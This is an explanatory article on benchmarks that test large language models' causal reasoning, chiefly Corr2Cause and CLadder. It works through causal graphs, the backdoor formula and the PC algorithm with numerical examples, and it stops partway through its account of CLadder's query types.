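# Causal reasoning benchmarks for large language models and what they reveal about internal causal models

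## What do causal reasoning and an internal causal model mean?

Causal reasoning means finding out what causes what, predicting the effects of an action, and judging what would have happened if something had been different. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Since 2023, researchers have written a series of benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well these models reason about causes. Some of the questions are about familiar subjects such as illness or the weather. Others are about variables with names like A, B and C, and a solver has to answer them by applying rules.

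The scores have drawn interest partly because they might indicate whether a language model represents cause and effect internally. A person who can tell what a drug will do, and why, presumably has some mental picture of how the drug, the illness and the recovery are related. People disagree about whether a language model that gives the same answers has anything comparable inside it, and they often use the same words for different things. The benchmarks take most of their vocabulary from causal inference, a field that draws on statistics, computer science and philosophy.

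### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. The graph has no cycles, meaning that following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. Smoking may be a direct cause of lung cancer in a diagram with only those two variables, but an indirect cause once cell damage is added between them.

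A third variable can be related to the two under study as a confounder, a mediator or a collider. A confounder is a common cause of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the example of people who sleep in their clothes and wake up with a headache. Drinking alcohol causes both, and the association disappears among people who drank the same amount. A mediator lies on the causal path between the two variables, as when a drug protects the heart by putting a chemical into the blood. A collider is a common effect. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated faults that can each stop a car from starting, but a driver who knows that the car won't start and that the tank is full will suspect the battery. Looking only at cases with the same value of a confounder or mediator therefore removes the association that runs through it, while doing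 the same with a collider creates an association.

For this reason, investigators can use correlations to identify a collider, but not to distinguish a mediator from a confounder. In the chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C, A and C are generally correlated, but they are independent among cases with the same value of B. These graphs form a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that, without extra information such as the order of events in time, investigators can generally use probabilities to narrow the graph down only to such a class.

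A graph shows which variables depend on which and leaves out how. A structural causal model, or SCM, supplies the rest: for each variable, an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model omits. The same encyclopedia entry describes a gas grill, with no noise at all, in three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
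- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now suppose somebody sets the flame to 1 by other means, say with kerosene and a match. We represent this by replacing the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and solving again. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because setting the flame changes only its effects, not its causes. In the graph, the intervention removes every arrow that points into Flame and leaves the others in place.

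The notation for this operation is do(Flame = 1), and the do-operator distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. Someone who sees a low flame on an ordinary evening can conclude that the knob is probably at low, but someone who used kerosene to make the flame low learns nothing about the knob from the flame.

### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, now known as the ladder of causation, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

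| Level | Everyday question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | P(y \| x) |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | P(y \| do(x)) |
| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(y_x \| x′, y′) |

The last expression is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that in fact X was x′ and Y was y′.

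Someone who can answer the questions on one level can also answer those on the levels below it, but not necessarily those above. Pearl's example is a shop that wants to double a price. The shop cannot predict the result from its sales records, because customers will react to the new price, and past price rises may have happened in quite different circumstances. An experiment would answer the question. But no experiment can show whether a particular patient who took a drug and got better would have recovered without it, since nobody can rerun that patient's illness. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) says, a little more cautiously, that a lower level "virtually" underdetermines the ones above it. An SCM determines the answers on all three levels, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes, so it is a convenient source of test questions with known answers.

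Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them using the example of a patient who did not recover. If a doctor intervened to give her the drug and then saw that she had not recovered, the probability that she recovered is zero. The counterfactual question is how likely she would have been to recover with the drug, given only that she did not recover. Her failure to recover makes it less likely that she had the drug and more likely that her immune system is weak, and the answer must account for both.

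Pearl concluded from this that a machine learning system stays on the bottom level if it only optimises some property of observed data, however good the fit. The argument clearly applies to a program that receives passive measurements of some variables. Text is different because it includes reports of randomised trials, explicit statements about causes and textbooks of causal inference, so the ladder alone is not enough to determine what a language model can learn.

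### A drug that looks harmful

Let Z = 1 mean that a patient is severely ill, X = 1 that she takes a certain drug, and Y = 1 that she recovers. Severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, so Z is a confounder, and the graph has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Half the patients are severely ill, so P(Z=1) = 0.5. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among the severely ill, 30% recover with the drug and 20% without it; among the mildly ill, 90% and 80%. For a thousand patients this comes to:

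| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 120 of 400 recover (0.30) | 20 of 100 recover (0.20) |
| Mildly ill | 90 of 100 recover (0.90) | 320 of 400 recover (0.80) |
| All patients | 210 of 500 recover (0.42) | 340 of 500 recover (0.68) |

The drug raises recovery by ten percentage points in every row but the bottom one, where it looks dangerous because recovery is 0.42 with the drug and 0.68 without it. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses when the population is divided into groups.

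P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.42

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

Each line is an average over severe and mild cases, but the weights differ because 80% of the people who took the drug were severely ill, compared with only 20% of those who did not take it. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of being sicker to begin with.

What a doctor wants to know is P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), the recovery rate if everybody took the drug. The observed probabilities come from the product P(Z) × P(X | Z) × P(Y | X, Z). An intervention on X overrides the middle factor, the doctors' habit of treating the severe cases, and leaves the other two as they were. The mix of patients therefore stays at half and half:

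P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.60

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.50

So the drug helps. The general equation is the backdoor formula, which is valid when no variable in Z is an effect of X and Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. These are the "back door" paths through which a common cause makes X and Y vary together.

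Such reversals occur in practice. *Chapter 2 Correlation and Simpson's Paradox* reproduces kidney-stone data in which treatment A succeeded more often than treatment B for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). Large stones were present in 263 of the 350 patients who had treatment A, compared with only 80 of the 350 who had treatment B.

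Now keep every number in the drug table and turn one arrow round, so that X causes Z. Say that Z = 1 is a dangerous complication that develops after treatment, in 80% of the patients who take the drug and 20% of those who don't. Z has become a mediator. Comparing like with like on Z would now hide the main way in which the drug does its damage, and if nothing else confounds the comparison, the raw figures of 0.42 and 0.68 are the right answer after all. The drug harms. No calculation on the table can tell these two stories apart, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about its own pair of graphs: the choice to divide the population or not has to come from causal assumptions. (The second story also has a reversal without a confounder. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, contend that confounding cannot explain every case of the paradox.)

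Counterfactual questions require still more information. One such question about the first story is whether a severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. The answer depends on the equation for Y, including its noise term. One equation that fits the table gives each patient a random number U between 0 and 1, and the patient recovers if U is below 0.8 + 0.1X − 0.6Z. For severely ill patients, that threshold is 0.3 with the drug and 0.2 without it. Since this patient recovered with the drug, her U must be below 0.3. Without the drug (X = 0), she would recover only if her U were below 0.2, which has a probability of two thirds given that it is below 0.3. There is therefore a one-third chance that the drug made the difference.

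A second equation fits equally well. In it, severely ill patients without the drug recover when U is above 0.8, and everything else stays the same. Since 20% of them still recover, the table does not change, and neither do the figures of 0.60 and 0.50. But now no severely ill patient with a U below 0.3 would have recovered without the drug, so the drug certainly made the difference. Even with the graph and a perfect experiment, the probability that the drug made the difference could therefore be anywhere between one third and one.

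### Causal knowledge and formal causal reasoning

A solver can reach a correct causal answer by remembering it or by deriving it. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* We know from experience and common sense that touching a hot stove burns. By contrast, the rule that a correlation between A and B does not establish that A causes B holds for any A and B.

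Knowing that smoking causes lung cancer is causal knowledge, whereas solving the following problem takes formal causal reasoning. A system has only three variables, A, B and C, with no hidden causes. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, and the task is to determine whether A causes C. Since A and B are independent, no arrow joins them, so each must have an arrow to or from C. If C caused either or both of them, a chain or a fork would run through C and make A and B correlated, which they are not. Only A → C ← B remains, so A causes C. (This assumes that A and B are independent because of the graph's structure, not because two influences happen to cancel exactly.) Corr2Cause, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, consists of questions of this type. CLadder, another formal benchmark, supplies probabilities like those in the drug example and asks about all three levels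 of the ladder.

If "smoking" replaces A and "lung cancer" replaces C, the correct answer stays the same, but a model may now produce it without using the premises. A model could therefore score well on questions with familiar content while doing very little reasoning. Causal knowledge is still a legitimate part of answering causal questions. The drug example required knowing that severity comes before treatment, which nothing in the table showed. Pearl's scheme for answering causal queries also takes causal assumptions as an input, alongside the data and the question. A competent reasoner needs both causal knowledge and the ability to reason from premises, and a benchmark has to establish which of them its score reflects.

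Most everyday causal questions are about particular events. In their survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) distinguish general causal relations, such as smoking raising the risk of lung cancer, from questions about particular cases, such as whether smoking caused this patient's cancer. They also use "intervention" for questions about what will follow from an action in a story, and note that this differs from the classical meaning, which is manipulating the process that generates the data. A model can predict that ice cream left in the sun will melt without separating P(y | x) from P(y | do(x)). Two benchmarks that both report a score for intervention may therefore measure quite different skills.

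### What it would mean to have a causal model inside

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea that intelligent behaviour rests on an inner model to two psychologists, Kenneth Craik and Edward Tolman. Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, and Tolman reported in 1948 that rats in a maze took shortcuts they had never used before. For neural networks, the usual term is "world model", which *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says lacks a precise definition.

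An implicit causal world model here means an internal structure that encodes what causes what in some domain and that the network uses to produce its answers or actions. It is implicit because the network does not write the structure out. If a language model draws a causal graph in its visible reasoning, that graph is an explicit causal model. The claim that a language model has an implicit causal world model can mean any of three things.

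People who say a system has an internal causal model may mean only that it answers as if it had one. This is a claim about outputs, so a benchmark score is direct evidence about it, but the claim is compatible with almost any mechanism. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. A table could likewise store the answers 0.60 and 0.50 for the drug.

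Or they may mean that the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, encode a causal model. For world models in general, Li and colleagues require that a simple function, often a linear one, can read a simplified state of the world from the activations. Researchers look for such a function by training a probe, a small predictor that takes the activations as input. The function has to be simple because a complicated probe could compute the state itself. The same kind of function must also be unable to read the state directly from the input, or the network has learned nothing that the data didn't already lay out. Li and colleagues consider only states, such as the position of a robot vacuum cleaner on a floor plan, and leave the effects of actions to later work. A causal model must include those effects. Activations that record which patients are severely ill don't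 show whether severity led to the treatment or the treatment to severity, and the answer in the drug example depended on that.

A model can also encode a structure in its activations but make little use of it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) therefore require both that the relevant property of the world can be recovered from the activations and that those activations contribute causally to the predictions. They gave language models a random walk over a hidden grid whose nodes were named after fruits, then asked which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. Demonstrations that assigned the fruits to the nodes differently improved the answers, although a probe recovered the grid about equally well with or without them. Erasing the grid from the activations hurt performance more when the model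 had seen demonstrations. The grid was spatial, not causal, but a model could likewise encode a causal structure without using it.

The remaining claim is that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from how the system behaves when conditions change. This requires more than good answers in one setting. If the share of severely ill patients rises from 50% to 90%, the correct figures for the drug fall from 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.36 and 0.26, so a table that stores the old figures would be wrong.

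*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) infers an agent's causal knowledge from the points at which it changes its decision, and a small version of the method works on the drug example. An agent earns a point for each correct bet on whether a patient recovers, and it always knows how the clinic has changed. The observer gives every patient the drug, but with probability p something prevents recovery. The chance of recovery is then (1 − p) × P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), and as p rises, a good agent bets on recovery until this chance falls below one half. If the agent switches at p = 1/6, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) must be 0.5 ÷ (5/6), or 0.60. The observer has inferred an interventional probability from the agent's bets alone, and Richens and Everitt prove a theorem that extends the idea to whole causal graphs. Such a reconstruction shows that the behaviour carries the information,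 but not what form the information takes inside the agent, because a huge lookup table with a correct entry for every possible change to the clinic would pass the same test.

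## Can language models tell when correlations establish causation?

Corr2Cause tests whether a language model can tell when a set of correlations proves a causal claim. Each question gives a premise and a claim. The premise lists the correlations and independences among two to six variables, and the claim is a statement such as "A directly causes B". The correct answer is "valid" if the premise guarantees the claim and "invalid" otherwise. An invalid claim can still be true, because the correlations may not settle whether A causes B.

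### From causal graphs to questions

Jin and colleagues generated the questions with a program that starts by listing every causal graph with two to six variables and discarding duplicates that differ only in their labels. This leaves 6 graphs with three variables, 31 with four, 302 with five and 5,984 with six.

The program then works out which variables each graph makes independent, using a rule about paths known as d-separation. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. Suppose we already know the values of some set of variables, Z. Knowing them blocks a path in either of these situations:

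- The path runs through a chain (→ B →) or a fork (← B →), and the middle variable is in Z.
- The path runs through a collider (→ B ←), and neither the collider nor anything it causes, directly or indirectly, is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between two variables, the graph implies that they are independent given Z.

Suppose a flat battery (A) or an empty tank (B) can stop a car from starting (C), which can make the driver late for work (D). The graph is A → C ← B with a further arrow C → D. A and B are independent because the only path between them runs through the collider C. They become dependent once we learn that the driver was late, because the car then probably didn't start, and finding a full tank would make a flat battery more likely. A and D are correlated through the chain A → C → D, but if we already know whether the car started, knowing the state of the battery doesn't help us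 predict whether the driver was late.

The program groups its 6,325 graphs into 2,376 Markov equivalence classes according to these independences. For each pair of variables in a class, it writes six claims: two that one variable directly causes the other (one for each direction), two that it does so only indirectly, one that they have a common cause, and one that they have a common effect. A claim is valid only if it holds in every graph of the class. Each six-variable class has 15 pairs and therefore 90 claims, so the 2,207 classes of this size account for 198,630 of the 207,972 questions. Jin and colleagues made the test set more even, with 522 six-variable questions and 514 five-variable questions out of 1,162.

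The labels depend on two assumptions. One is that there are no hidden variables, which the premise conveys with the phrase "closed system". The other, known as faithfulness, is that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, not because two influences happen to cancel exactly.

### Which patterns prove anything?

In the three-variable problem solved earlier, the correlations establish causation. If A and C are independent but both correlate with B, only the graph A → B ← C fits, so "A directly causes B" is valid.

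Now suppose that all three variables correlate, but A and C are independent given B. The equivalence class then has three members: the chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C, and the fork A ← B → C.

"A directly causes B" is true in A → B → C but false in the other two graphs, so it is invalid. "B directly causes A" is also invalid, although one of the two claims must be true. A solver can prove that A and B are causally connected but cannot prove any of the benchmark's 18 claims about these variables.

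With three variables there are only five possible patterns, apart from changes of label:

| Statistical relations | Graphs that fit | Valid claims out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| No variables correlate | 1 | 0 |
| Only A and B correlate | 2 | 0 |
| All correlate, but A and C are independent given B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B correlate, B and C correlate, A and C are independent | 1 | 3 |
| All correlate, with no independences | 6 | 0 |

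The valid claims are that A directly causes B, that C directly causes B, and that A and C have a common effect. These are 3 out of 90, or 3.33%, matching the share Jin and colleagues report for three variables. Larger graphs have more colliders to fix the direction of arrows, and the share of valid claims rises to 18.85% for six variables. Most claims are still invalid at every size, which matters a great deal for interpreting the scores.

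### The results of 2023

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models. In their test set 15.23% of the claims were valid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would have been right 84.77% of the time, and no model had a higher accuracy than that. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "valid" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of valid claims that the model finds):

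F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "invalid" has an F1 of zero. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 29.08 out of 100. The best score was 33.38, from BART MNLI, a smaller and older model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A fair coin would score about 23.3. Jin and colleagues report only 20.38 for uniform random guessing, which exaggerates GPT-4's lead over chance. Their random guesser's recall was 31.29%, so it must have answered "valid" less than a third of the time, rather than half.

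A program that always answers "valid" does better than either. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 15.23%, so its score is 2 × 15.23 × 100 ÷ 115.23, or 26.43. GPT-3 Curie, one of the models in the study, has exactly these figures. LLaMA-7B did nearly the same, finding 99.42% of the valid claims with an overall accuracy of 17.36%. GPT-4 beat the constant answer by less than three points. It had some ability to pick out valid claims, since 20.92% of the claims it called valid were, compared with 15.23% of claims picked at random, but a solver with a working method would do far better.

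Fine-tuning on Corr2Cause itself raised scores sharply. RoBERTa-Large MNLI, another model already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 94.74 afterward. Jin and colleagues then changed the test questions without changing the correct answers. RoBERTa's score fell to 55.45 when they reworded the claims and to 67.87 when they reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Other models lost even more with the reversed letters. GPT-2 fell from 89.18 to 31.70, not far above the score for the constant answer.

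Renaming the variables would not change the answers of a model that derived them from the premise, so much of the fine-tuned performance must have come from surface patterns. One of these may be the order of the letters. The program that generates the graphs avoids cycles by drawing arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the names follow that order, every valid claim of direct causation runs from an earlier letter to a later one, and reversing the alphabet makes that pattern misleading. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, shuffle the labels in their own causal training data to remove this clue.

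Still, 67.87 is well above 26.43, and the losses were uneven. With the new names, RoBERTa-Large MNLI kept an F1 above 70 on claims about direct causes, common causes and common effects. Its F1 on indirect causes fell to 45.45 for claims in one direction and 29.41 for claims in the other. Most of the indirect-cause claims it labeled valid were still valid, but it now missed most of the valid ones. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model some of the task's structure along with the shortcuts.

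### Walking a model through the PC algorithm

Long before language models, researchers had a procedure that answers every Corr2Cause question correctly. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour gave their first names to the PC algorithm, which recovers as much of a causal graph as independences allow. It has four steps:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Erase the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or given some others.
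3. Find each pair of unjoined variables that share a neighbour. If the neighbour is not among the variables that make the pair independent, point both arrows at it, because it is a collider.
4. Add an arrowhead to a remaining line wherever the opposite direction would create an extra collider or a cycle.

The car example starts with six lines, one between each pair of variables. A and B are independent, and A and D are independent given C, as are B and D. Erasing the lines between these three pairs leaves A – C, B – C and C – D. A and B are both linked to C, and they are independent when nothing is known about C, so A → C ← B. If the arrow between C and D ran from D to C, then C would be a collider between A and D, and knowing C would make them dependent. Knowing C makes them independent, so C → D. Without A and B in the premise, the correlation between C and D would not show which causes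 which.

*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti et al., 2024) turns the PC algorithm into a series of eight prompts called PC-SubQ. The first seven build the graph, and the eighth asks whether the claim holds in it. Finding colliders is the hardest step, so it takes four prompts. Each prompt includes worked examples of its task and only the earlier answers needed for it, not the model's full reasoning history.

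PC-SubQ gave all five models that Sgouritsa and colleagues tested higher F1 scores than five simpler ways of prompting did. Google's PaLM 2 gained especially, rising from 30 with ordinary worked examples to 64 with PC-SubQ. PC-SubQ also beat a prompt that just told the model to use the PC algorithm, so the models benefited from having the work divided up for them. Sgouritsa and colleagues then changed the variable names and the wording in their prompts but not in the test questions. Changing the names did not lower PaLM 2's score, and changing the wording lowered it only a little. This test was milder than the one the fine-tuned models faced, but the result suggests that PaLM 2 was following the steps and not copying the examples.

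Accuracy was close to 100% for graphs of two to four variables but still dropped for five and six. The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they seem, because a program that always answered "invalid" would have got every two-variable and four-variable question in this test set right. The drop at five and six variables is more informative, since most of the valid claims involve graphs of those sizes.

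### Reasoning models and extra training

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which should suit a task made up of many small deductions. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and the open model DeepSeek-R1. With a single prompt, o3-mini scored 66.28 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.57, more than double GPT-4's result from 2023. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar describe this as native ability, but their prompt casts the model as an expert on the PC algorithm and lists the algorithm's main steps, so the scores don't show whether either model would have thought of the method unaided.

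They then split the work into four prompts, with a small program that passes each result on to the next prompt in a tidy form. The score rose to 83.83 for o3-mini and 79.83 for DeepSeek-R1. The cost rose too: o3-mini went from about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question to about 11,000, and DeepSeek-R1 from 8,000 to over 25,000. Since each stage has its own correct answer, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar could see where the models went wrong. Their F1 scores at each stage, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

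| Stage | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Finding which variables are joined | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Finding the colliders | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Directing the remaining lines | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Judging the claim | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Some of the late mistakes follow from earlier ones, but many new ones arise when the model judges the claim. At that step, some lines in the graph still have no direction, and the model has to decide whether the claim holds whichever way they point. Sgouritsa and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which the model inferred the right graph and then treated an undirected line as an arrow. The models carried out the mechanical parts of the algorithm almost perfectly but had more trouble distinguishing what could be true from what must be true.

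Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also examined the mistakes of a conventional model, Llama 3.3 70B. They took about a hundred questions on which Llama made at least one mistake in deciding which variables to join, while a reasoning model built from it made none. A single statement that two variables are independent is enough to erase the line between them, but Llama was more likely to get a pair right when the premise contained several such statements. The average was 4.13 for the pairs it got right and 2.86 for those it got wrong. This suggests Llama was responding to the amount of evidence. The reasoning model repeatedly rechecked individual pairs and corrected itself. This comparison cannot show how often rechecking works, because the researchers chose questions on which the reasoning model made no errors.

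Newer models have improved much less when used without a reasoning mode or a detailed prompt. Dai and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off. On Corr2Cause, the version with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) scored 32.3, the 8-billion version 33.0 and the 32-billion version 34.5. The largest model scored only 2.2 points higher than the smallest, despite being eight times the size, and all three scored about the same as BART MNLI did in 2023.

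Dai and colleagues then trained the smaller models on 66,603 causal problems of 18 types, none taken from Corr2Cause. In these problems the solver calculates something from a given causal graph, such as the effect of an intervention, whereas in Corr2Cause the solver works back from correlations to the graph. Scores on Corr2Cause still rose, from 32.3 to 47.7 for Qwen3-4B, from 33.0 to 42.5 for Qwen3-8B, and from 22.4 to 35.4 for Olmo-3-7B. These gains are harder to attribute to memorised patterns than those of the models trained directly on Corr2Cause. They are also far smaller, and the best of the three models still scores well below o3-mini.

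Success on one causal benchmark can be a poor predictor of success on another. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model reached 93.5% accuracy on CaLM, a broad collection of causal questions, after training on the CauGym dataset. OpenAI's much larger o3 scored 55.4%. But according to Dai and colleagues, CauGym generates its problems with the same method as CaLM. When they trained their three models on CauGym, Corr2Cause scores rose by only five to eight points. Their models were smaller and their training method simpler, so the comparison is not exact, but the 93.5% is not a measure of causal reasoning in general.

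One attempt to go beyond six variables is *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026), which introduces an extended test with 18,000 questions on graphs of 7 to 24 variables. Roy and Parbhoo also propose a method in which the language model answers questions such as whether C would change if somebody set A, while a separate program updates the probability of each candidate graph. They report that this method matches fine-tuned models on Corr2Cause and beats them on the larger graphs, by a margin that increases with graph size.

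The evidence for this is weak. Every question in the extended test has the answer "invalid", so a program that always gave that answer would get a perfect score without using the graphs. The theoretical argument also has a problem. Roy and Parbhoo prove a limit on how differently certain kinds of predictor can score two nearly identical inputs, and illustrate it with a chain and a fork that have the same premise but, they say, require opposite answers. In Corr2Cause they require the same answer, because the chain and the fork belong to the same equivalence class and a claim that is true of only one is invalid for both. The language model in their method also cannot determine from the premise whether setting A would change C, since it would in the chain A → B → C but not in the fork. Whether models can solve larger graphs therefore remains open. On the original benchmark, the strongest systems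 of 2026 may well do better than o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are early reasoning models.

### Running an algorithm or understanding the evidence

A person who works through the PC algorithm on paper is reasoning about causes, and there is no obvious reason to deny that a language model doing the same is too. The model writes out a causal graph as it works, which is an explicit causal model as defined earlier. Its success is therefore evidence that it can build and use such a graph when given instructions, but little evidence about whether its activations represent one.

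A short program does this task perfectly, whereas a language model does it slowly and makes errors. Sgouritsa and colleagues raise the possibility that the model could call a program that runs the PC algorithm. The model would still have to recognise that the algorithm applies and translate the problem into the right input. With the most successful prompts, the people who wrote them have already done this work by choosing the PC algorithm and dividing it into steps. Corr2Cause also supplies a complete and error-free list of independences. An investigator with real data has to estimate the independences from a limited sample and decide whether it is reasonable to assume that nothing important is missing.

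A general understanding of when correlation is informative would include knowing which conclusions depend on which assumptions, and this could be tested. If the car example may involve hidden variables, the correlation between A and C no longer proves that A causes C, because a cold night might flatten the battery and separately stop the engine from starting without changing the listed independences. It still follows that C causes D. If a hidden variable produced the whole correlation between C and D, C would be a collider between A and that variable, and knowing C would make A and D dependent, which the premise rules out.

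So if the premise no longer excludes hidden variables, a solver that understands why the algorithm works should withdraw the claim about A and C but keep the claim that C causes D, while one that has only learned the four steps would still accept both. Even a perfect score on Corr2Cause would not distinguish these two solvers, because every premise in the benchmark describes a closed system. Jin and colleagues suggest adding hidden common causes in a future extension.

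## How well do language models answer formal causal queries?

Corr2Cause tests whether models can tell what a set of correlations implies about the causal graph, while CLadder gives them the graph and some probabilities and tests whether they can work out what follows. Zhijing Jin, the first author of the Corr2Cause study, released CLadder in 2023 with a different group of colleagues. Every CLadder question is yes-or-no, so guessing gets about 50% right. OpenAI's models scored a little above that in 2023 and about 94% in 2026.

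### How CLadder makes a question

A program writes the questions. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) reprints one about a married couple and their alarm clock, and that question illustrates the steps.

1. The program chooses a causal graph. In this one the husband affects the alarm both directly and through his wife, who is a mediator. CLadder draws on ten families of textbook graphs with three or four variables, each of which has only two possible values, as *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes.
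2. It chooses a type of query, here the direct effect of the husband on the alarm.
3. It chooses probabilities for the graph. The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time if her husband hasn't set it and 24% of the time if he has. The chance that it rings is:

| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Husband sets it | 0.41 | 0.86 |

4. A causal inference engine, a program that applies the rules of causal inference to the graph, finds the right formula and computes the answer. Here the direct effect is 0.32.
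5. Templates turn all of this into a short story with a question at the end.

The story asks the solver to imagine a world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships", which rules out hidden confounders. It then lists the arrows in words, gives the six probabilities and asks whether the husband would positively affect the alarm clock if we disregard the effect through his wife. Since 0.32 is above zero, the answer is yes. Had the template used "negatively", the answer would have been no. The familiar-sounding part of the dataset contains 4,345 questions of each kind, according to Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*

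### The ten types of query

CLadder has three types of query about association, three about intervention and four about counterfactuals.

| Type | Level | What the solver has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | Association | Is the alarm more likely to ring than not? |
| Correlation | Association | Is it more likely to ring on days when the husband has set it? |
| Explaining away | Association | Among cases with the same common effect, does one cause make the other less likely? |
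| Average treatment effect | Intervention | Would making the husband set the alarm raise the chance that it rings? |
| Backdoor adjustment | Intervention | To find an effect, should we compare all cases together, or case by case according to a third variable? |
| Collider bias | Intervention | Two causes correlate among cases selected for their common effect. Does one affect the other? |
| Deterministic counterfactual | Counterfactual | Given fixed rules with no element of chance, would the outcome have been different if one variable had been? |
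| Effect of treatment on the treated | Counterfactual | Would those who had the treatment have done worse without it? |
| Natural direct effect | Counterfactual | What does the cause do apart from its effect through the mediator? |
| Natural indirect effect | Counterfactual | What does the cause do through the mediator alone? |

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the difference that an intervention makes across the whole population:

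ATE = E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)]

E is the average, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of yes. Nothing in the alarm story causes the husband's behaviour, so intervening on it gives the same probabilities as observing it. The alarm rings with probability 0.76 × 0.41 + 0.24 × 0.86 = 0.52 if he sets it and 0.26 × 0.08 + 0.74 × 0.54 = 0.42 if he doesn't, so the effect of setting it is 0.10.

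If the graph has a confounder, the engine uses the backdoor formula. In a question that Shrestha and colleagues reprint, a manager may sign a letter dismissing an employee. The confounder is the chief executive, who influences both the manager and a director who can get the employee fired by another route. The chief executive wants the employee gone in 26% of cases. The manager's signature raises the chance of dismissal from 63% to 98% in those cases and from 43% to 81% in the others, so its average effect is 0.26 × 0.35 + 0.74 × 0.38, or 0.37. The question is whether the signature decreases the chance of dismissal, and the answer is no because the effect is positive.

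The natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) separate the routes by which a cause works. Let M be the mediator, M(x) the value it would take if X were x, and Y(x, m) the outcome if X were x and M were m. Then:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

For the direct effect, the husband sets the alarm but his wife behaves as she would have if he hadn't. No experiment can put the same couple in both situations on the same morning, so these are counterfactual quantities. With no confounders, the engine can still compute them from the probabilities in the story:

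NDE = Σ_m P(M=m | X=0) × [P(Y=1 | X=1, M=m) − P(Y=1 | X=0, M=m)]

= 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.32

NIE = Σ_m P(Y=1 | X=0, M=m) × [P(M=m | X=1) − P(M=m | X=0)]

= 0.08 × (0.76 − 0.26) + 0.54 × (0.24 − 0.74) = −0.23

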